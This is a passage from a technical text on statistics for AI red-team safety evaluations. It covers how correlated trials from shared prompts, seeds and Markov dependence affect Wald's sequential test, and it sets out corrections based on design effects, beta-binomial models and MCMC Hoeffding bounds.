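Identical outputs are an extreme form of exchangeable correlation. The simplest model of serial correlation is a *two-state Markov chain*, in which the probability of harm depends only on whether the previous trial was harmful. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds describe such a chain by its long-run rate p and the correlation ρ between consecutive trials. The probability of harm is p(1 − ρ) after a harmless trial and p + ρ(1 − p) after a harmful one.

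Let ρ be 0.5. At a harm rate of 3%, the probability of harm is 1.5% after a harmless trial and 51.5% after a harmful one. Harmful outputs come in streaks of about two on average, with longer gaps between streaks. The probability of 145 harmless trials in a row, which is enough to clear the model, is 1.2% if the trials are independent and 11% in this chain. When all other paths to a verdict are included, the unchanged test falsely clears a model with a 3% harm rate in about 27% of runs and raises a false alarm for a model with a 1% harm rate in about 15%.

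The correct score for the chain has four possible steps, which Mousavi and Reynolds derive from the conditional probabilities. In the running example they are:

| Previous trial | Current trial | Unchanged score | Correct score at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | −0.0204 | −0.0101 |
| harmless | harmful | +1.099 | +1.099 |
| harmful | harmless | −0.0204 | −0.0204 |
| harmful | harmful | +1.099 | +0.0196 |

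The first harmful output in a streak counts in full, but each later one adds almost nothing because it would be about equally likely at either rate. A harmless output that follows another harmless one counts half as much as it would under independence. A model that produces no harmful outputs therefore needs 291 trials to be cleared, about twice as many as with independent trials.

### Negative dependence

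Trials can also be negatively dependent, so that one harmful result makes others less likely. *Consecutive Sequential Probability Ratio Tests of Multiple Statistical Hypotheses* (2012) gives the example of drawing items from a finite population without putting them back.

In a hypothetical library of 200 prompts, each prompt always gives the same result, and an evaluator tries them in random order without repeats. At a harm rate of 1%, two prompts give harmful outputs. Wald's unchanged test needs at least three harmful outputs for an alarm, so a false alarm is impossible. At 3%, six prompts give harmful outputs, and the test can clear the model only if all six are among the last 55 prompts tried. The probability of this is about 0.035%, far below the limit of 5%.

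The test is *conservative* here, meaning that it makes fewer errors than its limits allow but takes more trials than necessary. With the correct likelihood ratio, it would clear the model after 103 harmless prompts instead of 145. It would also raise an alarm at the third harmful prompt, whenever it came, because a library with a 1% harm rate has only two. With the unchanged score, more than nine in ten runs at a rate of 1% go through the whole library without a verdict, and by then the evaluator knows the library's harm rate exactly and no longer needs a test.

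Negative dependence is unlikely to compensate for positive correlation elsewhere in a run. The probability that two trials are both harmful cannot be below zero, so at a harm rate of 1% the correlation between them cannot be lower than about −0.01, though it can be as high as 1. The effect in the library is large only because every pair of prompts has a slight negative correlation and there are many pairs.

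### Charts and tests that assumed zero correlation

Industrial statisticians faced the same problem with control charts, which are used to detect a rise in the share of defective items on a production line. The *Bernoulli CUSUM chart* uses the same steps as Wald's score but resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. Because the chart can signal an alarm but has no rule for accepting the process, statisticians usually measure false alarms by the average number of items before one occurs while the defect rate is still acceptable.

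Mousavi and Reynolds calculated how this number changes when the items follow a two-state Markov chain but the chart assumes independence. One of their charts is close to the running example. Its acceptable defect rate is 1%, and it should quickly detect a rate of 2.5%.

| Correlation between neighbouring items | Average number of items before a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 18,465 |
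| 0.10 | 12,661 |
| 0.20 | 6,988 |
| 0.50 | 2,271 |

An evaluator could easily overlook a correlation of 0.1, but it more than doubles the frequency of false alarms. A correlation of 0.5 makes them almost 13 times as frequent. The older Shewhart chart, which counts defects in blocks of 100 items, does about as badly.

One remedy is to keep the old score and move the alarm limit further out. This restores the false-alarm rate but wastes some of the evidence. At a correlation of 0.2, with both charts set to give a false alarm about every 16,800 items, the adjusted chart takes 626 items on average to detect a rise to 2.5%, compared with 510 for the chart with the correct four-step score. The calculation assumes that the correlation is known and stays the same when the defect rate rises. A red team would need to check both assumptions, since a change to a model might alter the correlation between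 its outputs as well as its harm rate.

These charts show only false alarms and delays. Zhang, Khanduri and Varshney (2019), in *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations*, simulated a test with two verdicts. Three sensors send noisy readings to a central computer, which decides whether a signal is present. The readings are independent over time but correlated across sensors at any given moment. One version of the test multiplies the sensors' separate likelihood ratios as if the readings were independent, and the other uses their joint likelihood. Both error limits are 1%.

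When the readings were correlated only in the presence of a signal, the first version missed 12.5% of signals. Its false alarms stayed within the limit at 0.6%, because the readings without a signal were independent. When the readings were correlated under both hypotheses, the first version's false alarms rose to 2.5%, and it still missed 12.5% of signals. The version with the joint likelihood met both limits, with 0.9% false alarms and 0.1% missed signals.

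The correct test was also faster, averaging 2.8 rounds of readings instead of 12.3, not counting the 100 observations used beforehand to estimate the correlation. Correlation sped it up because the pattern of correlation differed between the hypotheses, so the pattern was itself evidence of a signal. Repeated prompts offer no such advantage if outputs from the same prompt agree equally often in a safe and an unsafe model.

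Li and Mei (2016), in *Effect of bivariate data's correlation on sequential tests of circular error probability*, studied weapons and navigation systems aimed at a circular target. Each shot has a horizontal and a vertical error, and the test concerns the probability that a shot lands outside the circle. If the test is designed for uncorrelated horizontal and vertical errors but they are correlated, at least one of its error probabilities exceeds its limit. The details depend on whether the hypothesised probability of a miss is above or below about 13.5%. The correlation is between the two coordinates of each shot, and successive shots are independent.

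Xu and Mei, in *Optimal Robust Sequential Tests of Circular Nonconforming Probability*, later showed that a tester can avoid the problem by scoring each shot as a hit or a miss. Wald's test on these scores is valid however the two coordinates are related. They also proved that no other test with the same error limits has a smaller worst-case expected sample size, if the tester assumes nothing about where shots land. The method works because all the dependence is within a shot and each shot yields one score. An evaluator could apply the same idea by counting the ten outputs of a prompt as one trial.

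### Tests with the correct likelihood

When the form of the dependence is known, Wald's method often needs little change. Phatarfod (1969) considered measurements that follow a normal Markov sequence, in which each deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus independent random noise. If ρ is known, one can test the mean by subtracting ρ times the previous measurement from each new one. The resulting differences are independent, so all of Wald's theory applies to them, including the formula for the expected sample size.

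Testing ρ itself is harder because the steps of the score remain dependent. Wald's boundaries still limit the errors, but Phatarfod had to replace the identity from which Wald derived the operating characteristic and the expected sample size. In the new identity, the largest eigenvalue of an operator describing the chain replaces the single-trial average used for independent data. The results are approximate because they ignore the score's jumps past the boundaries and the influence of the first and last observations.

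The same approach gives the number of extra trials that the streaks require in the running example. With the four-step score and a correlation of 0.5, the average step at a harm rate of 1% is about −0.0045, roughly half its size for independent trials. The error limits still hold, but the expected sample size is therefore about 590 trials instead of 287.

Fuh extended the theory to *hidden Markov models*, in which the observations depend on an unobserved state that changes from step to step. In a red-team run, the hidden state might be how much the conversation has weakened the model's resistance. The likelihood of a run is then a sum over all sequences of hidden states, so the log-likelihood ratio is no longer a sum with one term per trial. Fuh writes it using products of random matrices and proves a version of Wald's formula for the expected sample size, with a correction for the states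 in which the run starts and ends. The approximate error probabilities have the same form as Wald's, but with the boundaries shifted slightly to allow for the dependence and for the log-likelihood ratio jumping past them.

Fuh also recovers part of the optimality theorem. As the error limits shrink towards zero, the test's expected sample size stays within a fixed number of trials of the smallest possible. This difference may not matter for a test that takes thousands of trials. The result is less informative at limits of 5%, because it does not establish how large that fixed number is.

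Other work relaxes the assumptions further. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) treats general dependent data and uses Wald's likelihood ratio identity, the same comparison of P0 and P1 that underlies the error bound, to bound the length of any competing test. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) also drops independence, but its upper bound on the number of samples requires an extra condition limiting the rate of correlation.

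All these tests need a joint likelihood, and a red team rarely has one. Mousavi and Reynolds assume an earlier data set so large that errors in estimating p and ρ are negligible. At a harm rate of 1%, a thousand trials contain about ten harmful outputs, too few to estimate precisely how often one follows another. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the evaluator enters 0.2, the score is again not the true likelihood ratio, and Wald's proof no longer guarantees either error limit.

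## Shared prompts and seeds: intracluster correlation and effective sample size

A red team that doesn't know the joint likelihood of a run may still be able to measure how closely outputs from the same prompt resemble each other. Survey statisticians express this resemblance as one number, the *intracluster correlation* ρ, and use it to convert a clustered sample into an equivalent number of independent trials. The conversion gives the right variance for an observed harm rate, but Wald's test depends on more than the variance.

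### From ρ to the design effect

Suppose each prompt has its own probability q of eliciting harm, and outputs are independent once the prompt is fixed. Over the whole source of prompts, q averages to the harm rate p. Two outputs from one prompt are both harmful with a probability equal to the average of q², which exceeds p² by the variance of q. Dividing this excess by the variance of a single trial gives the correlation:

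ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

ρ is 0 if all prompts are equally dangerous and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. When one prompt in fifty elicits harm half the time and the others never do, as in an earlier example, ρ is about 0.49. After one harmful output, the next output from the same prompt is harmful with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 1% and ρ = 0.25, this probability is about 26%.

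Now take m outputs from one prompt. The variance of their sum contains m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). The variance of their average is therefore

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term that comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. With K independently drawn prompts, the variance of the observed harm rate is

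p(1 − p)/K × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Drawing more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p)/K. The *effective sample size*, which is the number of trials Km divided by the design effect, can never exceed K/ρ. For 100 prompts and ρ = 0.25, the limit is 400:

| Outputs per prompt | Trials | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
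| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.25 | 160 |
| 5 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.25 | 308 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 5.75 | 348 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 25.75 | 388 |

The fixed-sample test in the running example needs 530 independent trials. By this measure, the evaluator would need at least 133 such prompts, and 100 would not be enough however many responses were sampled from each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/3. Sampling each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited sampling would cut it by two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent. In that example, temperature zero would make every question a certain success or a certain failure and raise ρ from 1/3 to 1.

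The floor applies only if the prompts are a sample from a larger population. An evaluator who cares only about the harm rate on these 100 prompts can bring the variance as close to zero as they like by sampling each prompt enough times. But most claims about a model concern untested prompts. If the prompts come from templates, the templates may be the independent draws, in which case K is the number of templates.

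### Seeds as a crossed source

Prompts and seeds are *crossed* when an evaluator runs every prompt with the same set of seeds. Each trial then belongs to two clusters, one for its prompt and one for its seed. Let ρP be the correlation between trials that share only a prompt, and ρS the correlation between trials that share only a seed. With K prompts and S seeds, each combination run once, the design effect becomes

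1 + (S − 1)ρP + (K − 1)ρS.

A run with many prompts and few seeds multiplies ρS by a large number, so even a small ρS can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Larsen's 876 prompts and five seeds give 4,380 trials per model at each temperature. If ρP were 0.25 and ρS were 0, the effective sample size would be 2,190. If ρS were 0.01 instead, it would be about 407, but correcting for prompts alone would still give 2,190. Adding prompts would hardly help, because five seeds limit the effective sample size to 5/0.01, or 500.

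A shared seed could plausibly correlate the outcomes of different prompts. If the software restarts its random-number generator for each prompt, it draws the first word of every output with the same random numbers. Where that word determines whether the model refuses or complies, one seed could push many borderline prompts toward compliance at once. Larsen's rates of changed verdicts can't show whether this happens, because they come from comparing seeds within each prompt. A better check would be to test whether the five seeds' average harm rates over all prompts differ by more than chance would explain. Until someone finds such a difference, the seed effect is only a possibility. Using a fresh seed for every trial and recording it avoids the problem without any drawback, and also prevents accidental duplicates of the same prompt and seed.

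Crossing can also help when two models answer the same prompts, because the difficulty of the prompts partly cancels out of the difference between their scores. Miller calculates that, in the same example with sampling noise removed, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. A test against a fixed threshold doesn't get this benefit because it has no second model's score to subtract.

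### How large the correlation is in practice

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects.

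Two studies from 2026 report ρ for shared prompts directly. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by putting 350 prompts to eight Gemini variants under three guardrail conditions. Its 8,830 responses have an effective sample size of about 1,716. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four models 120 questions five times each, such as who the best estate agent in a city is, and recorded whether each answer named a person. The 2,400 answers have an effective sample size of 407.

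Zhang and Martinez collected repeated verdicts from single judges, and these were even more strongly correlated. In contrast, Bhardwaj and colleagues found design effects close to 1 for agent missions, where each mission was its own cluster in the main runs.

| Source | What the trials share | Trials per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | – | – | – | 1.00–1.16 |
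| Miller, RACE-H | a passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Miller, MGSM | a maths problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | a prompt, across models | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| Żatuchin | a prompt, across models | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and Martinez | an item and a judge | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |
| Miller, DROP | a passage | 16.4 | 0.54 | 9.3 |

The ρ values for Miller's benchmarks follow from the design-effect formula and the average cluster size. The values for the two reading tests are somewhat too high if passages have unequal numbers of questions. The two studies of shared prompts pool several models, so their ρ probably understates how much repeated outputs from a single model agree.

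Bhardwaj and colleagues found low design effects even though their language-model agents' results were strongly correlated within each mission. In one of their designs, three workers attempted the same mission without seeing each other's output. When at least one of two workers running the same model failed, both failed 83% to 85% of the time. Trials from different missions were nearly independent, so the design effect depends heavily on which trials an evaluator groups together.

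Unlike the studies in the table, Larsen's counts harmful outputs. It doesn't report ρ, but its figures imply a minimum. Copyright requests made up 112 of the 876 prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with them 45.9% of the time, against 5.9% for all prompts, so they account for nearly all of the full compliance. If only full compliance counts as harmful, this difference between topics alone implies a ρ of about 0.42, and differences between prompts on the same topic can only raise it. The model's 17,520 responses would then be equivalent to fewer than 2,000 independent ones.

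Some researchers avoid the problem by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, samples 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and bases inference on the questions. This is sensible because, at ρ = 0.25, the 400 answers would be worth about 30 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, which would imply design effects between about 2.8 and 6.3 if clustering were the only cause.

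Correlation limits the benefit of adding judges, just as it limits the benefit of adding outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies Kish's formula to the errors of nine judges from seven model families and finds that they amount to about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

Readers can seldom make any of these corrections from published safety results. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported the dependence between trials.

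### Putting the effective sample size into Wald's test

An evaluator who knows the design effect might try to correct for the correlation by dividing every step of Wald's score by it, which requires only one extra number. With a design effect of 5.75, a harmful output would add 0.191 instead of 1.099, and the test would need 5.75 times as many trials to reach a boundary.

Tests with a fixed sample give some support for using the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy on about 30 texts from each of 20 people, with ρ near 0.1. Nominal 95% confidence intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. A further correction for having only 20 people raised this to 94.7%. The simulation covered a common outcome and a single look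 at the data, so it doesn't show how well these intervals would work for a red team, which tests for a rare outcome and looks repeatedly.

The repair also works when all outputs of a prompt agree, because the design effect then equals m and a prompt's m outputs together count as one trial. Between this extreme and independence, ρ does not determine the error rates. Consider two sources of prompts with a harm rate of 1% and ρ = 0.25:

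- In the first, 3.9% of prompts elicit harm about 26% of the time, and the rest never do.
- In the second, 0.25% of prompts always elicit harm, and the rest do so 0.75% of the time.

With 20 outputs per prompt, both sources have a design effect of 5.75. The repaired test, checked after each prompt, raises a false alarm in about 3% of runs for the first source and about 8% for the second. In the second source, a prompt that always elicits harm adds 3.8 to the score, so drawing one can push the test past its upper boundary of 2.944. The two sources have the same variance, but a sequential test's false-alarm rate also depends on how large the rare jumps are. For this reason, Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial likelihood "a first-order heuristic rather than an identity".

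### Estimating ρ from a few harmful outputs

The evaluator also has to get ρ from somewhere. One output per prompt gives no information about it, and even repeated outputs give little when harm is rare. Suppose 100 prompts with ten outputs each produce ten harmful outputs in total. A simple estimate of ρ compares the share of same-prompt pairs that are both harmful with the square of the harm rate. The result depends almost entirely on where the ten harmful outputs fall:

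| How the ten harmful outputs fall | Estimated ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| two from each of five prompts | 0.10 | 521 |
| six from one prompt, one from each of four others | 0.33 | 254 |
| all from one prompt | 1.00 | 100 |

A run with no harmful outputs gives no estimate of the intracluster correlation, yet such runs are the most likely to end in a clearance. They may also be common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled each prompt three times at temperature zero and, for several models, found no failures on a large majority of prompts, so those prompts contribute no harmful pairs.

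A test that treats an estimate as exact can exceed its stated error limit, even when the estimate is fairly good. In the SPRT for stored procedures from *Many Steps into One*, with a stated limit of 5%, the actual error rate can reach 34% when the tester estimates accuracy from 20 runs, 25% with 100 runs and 8% with 1,000. These figures are for accuracy and do not carry over to ρ, but the same problem arises because an estimate of ρ that is too low makes the test stop too soon.

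The evaluator could instead use an upper bound on ρ, as Kaur's reporting template allows. This is safer than using a point estimate but requires more trials, and the two sources above still have different error rates.

### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

A better approach is to model how the probability of harm varies across prompts and compute the likelihood from that model. The usual choice is a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of harmful outputs from a prompt then has a *beta-binomial* distribution, which p and ρ determine. Kaur therefore prefers it to the effective sample size.

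The model gives the probability that the next output from a prompt is harmful. After j outputs, k of them harmful, it is

(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ).

An evaluator can compute this at p0 and at p1 and use the ratio to update the score after every trial. At ρ = 0.25, the first output from a new prompt adds 1.099 if it is harmful, as in Wald's test. A second harmful output from the same prompt adds only 0.057, because the first shows that the prompt probably tends to produce harmful outputs, whichever harm rate is true. Each additional harmless output from a prompt also changes the score less. With ten outputs per prompt, this test clears a model that produces no harmful outputs after 31 prompts. Wald's unchanged test would clear it after 15, and the test with the effective sample size after 47.

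If the beta-binomial model is correct and ρ is known, the score is the true log-likelihood ratio for the run. Wald's proof then applies in full, even if the evaluator stops partway through a prompt's trials. No correction based on the variance alone can guarantee this.

Hierarchical Bayesian models extend the idea to unknown ρ. The evaluator gives ρ a prior distribution, perhaps based on earlier runs, and averages the likelihood over it. Further levels can represent prompts within templates and templates within topics, and separate terms can represent seeds. Simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) show that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors give correct intervals for small benchmarks. When every result is the same, these standard errors are zero, which implies complete certainty. A Bayesian interval keeps a reasonable width, which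 helps an evaluator who has seen no harmful outputs yet.

Zhang and Martinez also used real data, estimating their judges' false acceptance rates without the human labels and then comparing the results with those labels. On the balanced half of the benchmark, nominal 95% intervals from a beta-binomial model contained the correct value in 19 of 21 settings, while those from a binomial model never did. The beta-binomial intervals were about twelve times as wide.

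Coverage still fell when correlation was strong. In simulations where the beta-binomial model was correct and each item had ten ratings, its 95% intervals for the total error rate covered the truth 95% of the time at ρ = 0.25, but 56% at 0.75 and 36% at 0.90. Zhang and Martinez had a harder problem than a red team that tests the rate measured by its judge, because they also had to infer each item's true label. But their results show that using the correct family of models does not guarantee accurate coverage.

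Averaging over a prior for ρ also weakens the error guarantee, because Wald's bound then limits only the average error probability over that prior. The error probability at the actual ρ may be higher. The choice of prior matters most when there is little data. For example, the prior that Bowyer and colleagues use to simulate clustered questions puts 63% probability on ρ above one half.

### When the fitted model is wrong

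Bhardwaj and colleagues make a more serious objection to fitted models. They consider a lower confidence bound on the probability that all components of a system succeed, computed from a fitted model of how the components depend on each other. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that if the model overstates the true probability by a fixed amount, the probability that the bound lies below the truth tends to zero as the sample size n grows. This happens because the bound's safety margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the overstatement stays the same.

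In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard dependence model, the Gaussian copula, puts the probability that all three succeed at 39.2%. Another distribution with the same single and pairwise probabilities puts it at 33.0%. When the Gaussian copula was fitted to data simulated from this second distribution, nominal 95% bounds were valid in 36% of samples of 250 missions and 1% of samples of 2,000. When the fitted model was correct, the bounds were valid 94% to 96% of the time at every sample size.

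An evaluator can estimate a harm rate with a simple average, without modeling dependence, so the theorem does not apply directly to it. A likelihood-ratio test is more sensitive to how dependence is modeled because it uses the whole distribution. The two sources of prompts described earlier have the same p and ρ, and therefore the same probability that two outputs from one prompt are both harmful. But the probability that three outputs from one prompt are all harmful is 0.07% in the first source and 0.25% in the second.

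A beta-binomial test with the correct ρ of 0.25 and 20 outputs per prompt fails badly for both sources. For the second source, at a harm rate of 1%, it raises a false alarm in about 74% of runs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, about 6% of prompts would produce any harmful outputs if the harm rate were 1%, and 18% would if it were 3%. The second source produces them in 14% of prompts, mostly one at a time, so a model with an acceptable rate of 1% looks like one with an unacceptable rate of 3%. For a source of the first kind with a harm rate of 3% and the same ρ, the test wrongly clears the model in about half of runs.

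Tightening both error limits from 5% to 1% makes the test collect more evidence, but it raises the false-alarm probability for the second source from about 74% to about 84%. The score drifts upwards on average, so a longer run is more likely to end at the wrong boundary. The cruder test, which uses the effective sample size, has a false-alarm probability of about 8% because the direction of its average drift depends only on the harm rate.

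The fitted model in the theorem uses only single and pairwise probabilities, but a red team with 20 outputs per prompt can also use the full count of harmful outputs for each prompt. Many prompts with a single harmful output and few with several would suggest that a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.25 is wrong, and fitting ρ to the full counts would probably give a lower value. This check needs a fair number of prompts with harmful outputs, and it has to use data from before the test. If the evaluator changes the statistical model partway through a run in response to its results, the two hypotheses no longer assign fixed probabilities to every possible run, and Wald's proof does not apply.

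## Tests built for Markov chain samples

The beta-binomial test limits both error rates only if its model of the prompts is right. If the trials form a Markov chain, the evaluator needs only one number, which measures how fast the influence of earlier trials fades. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Gyori and Paulin, 2014) uses this number to build one fixed-length test and two sequential ones. These tests have to allow for every chain in which that influence fades at least that fast, so they need far more trials than Wald's test, which averages 201 to 287 in the running example when the trials are independent.

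### Markov chain Monte Carlo and the spectral gap

Gyori and Paulin wrote their tests for *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a method for averaging a quantity over a probability distribution that can't be sampled directly. For example, a biologist may be able to calculate how well any set of reaction rates fits the data, but not draw sets in proportion to their probability. An MCMC program starts from one set and repeatedly proposes a random change. It accepts the change if the new set is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new set's probability divided by the current set's. Over a long run, the program visits each set in proportion to its probability, so a plain average over the visited sets approaches the average over the distribution. The samples are dependent because each one starts from the one before.

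In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. A distribution over the states is *stationary* if a chain that starts with it keeps it at every later step. A chain that starts with a stationary distribution is *reversible* if any sequence of states is as probable backwards as forwards, which means the chain moves between any two states equally often in both directions. Such a chain is always reversible if it has two states, such as harmful and harmless, because it has to leave a state before it can enter it again. A chain that tends to cycle through three states in one direction is not reversible.

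The *spectral gap* γ of a reversible Markov chain is 1 minus the second largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix, which lists the probabilities of moving between states. The largest eigenvalue is always 1. In the two-state chain that described streaks of harmful outputs, γ is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring trials. This chain behaves as if each step repeats the last result with probability ρ and draws a fresh one with probability γ. At γ = 1, every draw is fresh and the trials are independent. At γ = 0.1, the chain draws a fresh result about once in ten steps, and the variance of an average over a long run is 19 times as large as with independent trials.

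The tests assume that the chain has reached its stationary distribution. To get close to it, Gyori and Paulin discard at least the first 30/γ steps (*burn-in*), where γ is the chain's spectral gap. The tests also assume that the chain is reversible. For non-reversible chains, *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2012) gives similar inequalities that replace γ with a *pseudo-spectral gap*, which is computed from the chain and its time reversal.

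### Three tests from one inequality

All three tests rest on a Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. León and Perron (2004), in *Optimal Hoeffding bounds for discrete reversible Markov chains*, proved it for chains with finitely many states. Let S be the number of harmful outputs in n trials from a stationary reversible chain with harm rate p. In the form that Gyori and Paulin use,

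P(S ≥ np + t) ≤ exp(−γt²/n),

and the same bound holds for S ≤ np − t.

The fixed-length test raises an alarm if S is at least nr, where r is the threshold, and otherwise clears the model. For a model with a harm rate of r − δ or less, a false alarm requires S to exceed its expected value by at least nδ. Setting t = nδ limits the probability of this to exp(−γδ²n). The argument for false clearances is the same, so both error probabilities are at most ε if

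n ≥ ln(1/ε)/(γδ²).

The number of trials grows with 1/δ², as it does for independent trials, and halving the gap doubles it.

The second test is sequential and keeps the indifference region from r − δ to r + δ. It raises an alarm when S is at least nr + M and clears the model when S is at most nr − M, with

M = ln(2/√(εξ))/(2γδ).

The evaluator checks the count only at certain trials, each about 1 + ξ times as far into the run as the one before. With ξ = 0.3, a check at trial 1,000 is followed by checks at 1,300 and 1,690.

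The spacing between checks matters because Gyori and Paulin prove the error limit with a *union bound*, which says that the probability of an error in at least one check is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual checks. For a model at r − δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm at trial n to exp(−γ(nδ + M)²/n). This limit is tiny early in the run, when so few trials can hardly produce M excess harmful outputs, and late in the run, when the count has fallen far below the line. It peaks at n = M/δ, where the formula for M makes it εξ/4. Gyori and Paulin show that the sum over all checks is at most ε, provided that neither ε nor ξ exceeds 0.4. Checking after every trial would add many nearly equal terms around the peak, and M would have to be larger to keep the sum within ε.

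This test eventually stops even if the true harm rate lies inside the indifference region. An evaluator who needs a maximum length can stop at trial 6M/δ and base the decision on whether the observed rate is above r. For a model outside the region, few runs last that long, so the extra error is at most (1 + ξ)εξ/4.

The third test has no indifference region and only asks which side of r the harm rate is on. Its boundary widens as the run goes on. At the i-th check, after n trials, the count has to differ from nr by at least

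√((n/γ)(ln(1/ε) + 1 + 2 ln i)).

The union bound works because the error probability at the i-th check is at most ε/(e × i²), and these terms add up to less than ε. By the earlier argument about single thresholds, the test is not guaranteed to finish, and the time it takes grows without limit as the harm rate approaches r.

The distance Δ between the true harm rate and r is at least δ outside the indifference region. For small ε and ξ, Gyori and Paulin's bounds on the expected length are approximately ln(1/(εξ))/(4γδΔ) for the second test and 4 ln(1/(εξ))/(γΔ²) for the third, so the third test has the smaller bound only if Δ is more than 16δ. In the running example, a model that should be cleared is at most 2δ below the threshold, since its harm rate can't be negative, so the second test has the smaller bound. The third test, which has no indifference region, could raise an alarm sooner,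 but by these bounds only for a model whose harm rate is above 18%.

### A thousand chains on a cell-signalling model

Gyori and Paulin tried the tests on a model of the JAK-STAT pathway, which carries signals into the nucleus of a cell. The model has four unknown reaction rates. For each set of rates that the chain visited, the program simulated the cell and scored 1 if the amount of STAT protein in the nucleus reached a given level. Gyori and Paulin used the tests to decide whether the probability of reaching that level was above or below a threshold.

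Gyori and Paulin ran 1,000 independent chains of 2 million steps each, after 50,000 steps of burn-in, and used the average over all chains, 0.8875, as the true value. The sequential test with an indifference region had an error rate of at most 0.003 at all the thresholds, widths and error limits they tried, and the test without one had an error rate of at most 0.001. Both figures are below every error limit in the experiment. They suggest that M could be smaller than their formula requires, so that the test would stop sooner.

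The errors are so rare partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance of a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.25. The variance is only 0.10 at a probability of 0.8875 and about 0.01 at a harm rate of 1%, so the tests will probably be even more conservative for a red team measuring a rate that low.

Each chain's gap, γ, was unknown, so the program estimated it from how quickly the correlation between distant steps faded and used the estimate in the formulas. The proofs cover only the true value. If an estimate were twice the true gap, the fixed-length test would run half as many trials as it needs, and its guaranteed error limit would rise from 5% to 22%. The experiment is reassuring because its error rates include the effect of estimating γ, but each estimate was based on 2 million steps.

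### The mixing time of a single score

The gap of a whole chain reflects its slowest-changing property, which may have nothing to do with the score. *Function-Specific Mixing Times and Concentration Away from Equilibrium* (Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a walker on a large circle with an even number of positions. At each step the walker stays put with probability one half and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring positions. The number of steps before its position is nearly independent of where it started grows with the square of the circle's size. But after one step, the walker is equally likely to be on an odd or an even position, wherever it was before, so recording only odd or even gives independent coin flips.

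Rabinovich and colleagues replace 1/γ with the *function-specific mixing time* T(d). This is the number of steps after which the expected score is within d of its long-run average, whatever the starting state. They prove a Hoeffding bound with this quantity and obtain the same three kinds of test. For the sequential test with an indifference region, the boundary becomes

M = 8T(δ/2) × ln(2/√(εξ))/δ.

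They describe this as roughly γT(δ/2) times the older boundary, but the true ratio is 16γT(δ/2), because their formula contains a factor of 8 and they quote Gyori and Paulin's M at twice its actual value. The new boundary is closer only if the score mixes more than 16 times as fast as 1/γ suggests.

Their fixed-length test also differs from Gyori and Paulin's in that it gives a verdict only if the observed rate is outside the indifference region. Otherwise it reports indifference, which does not count as an error. In the running example, a model at exactly 1% would get no verdict in about half of runs.

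The largest gain is in burn-in. In one of Rabinovich and colleagues' examples, a chain sorts ten reaction times into two groups, and the score is whether it has correctly separated patients from healthy subjects. The chain's spectral gap is about 0.00038. The standard bound allows up to 31,253 steps for the expected score to come within 0.01 of its long-run average, but the expected score actually takes 96. Their sharpest bound gives 98, so an evaluator could discard 98 steps where Gyori and Paulin's rule would discard about 78,000. By the ratio above, M would shrink much less, to about 60% of its old value for δ = 0.02.

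The sharpest bound requires the eigenvectors of the chain's transition matrix, which are practical to compute only for a small chain with known probabilities. A version of the bound that needs less information still gives 25,374 steps.

### The cost in the running example

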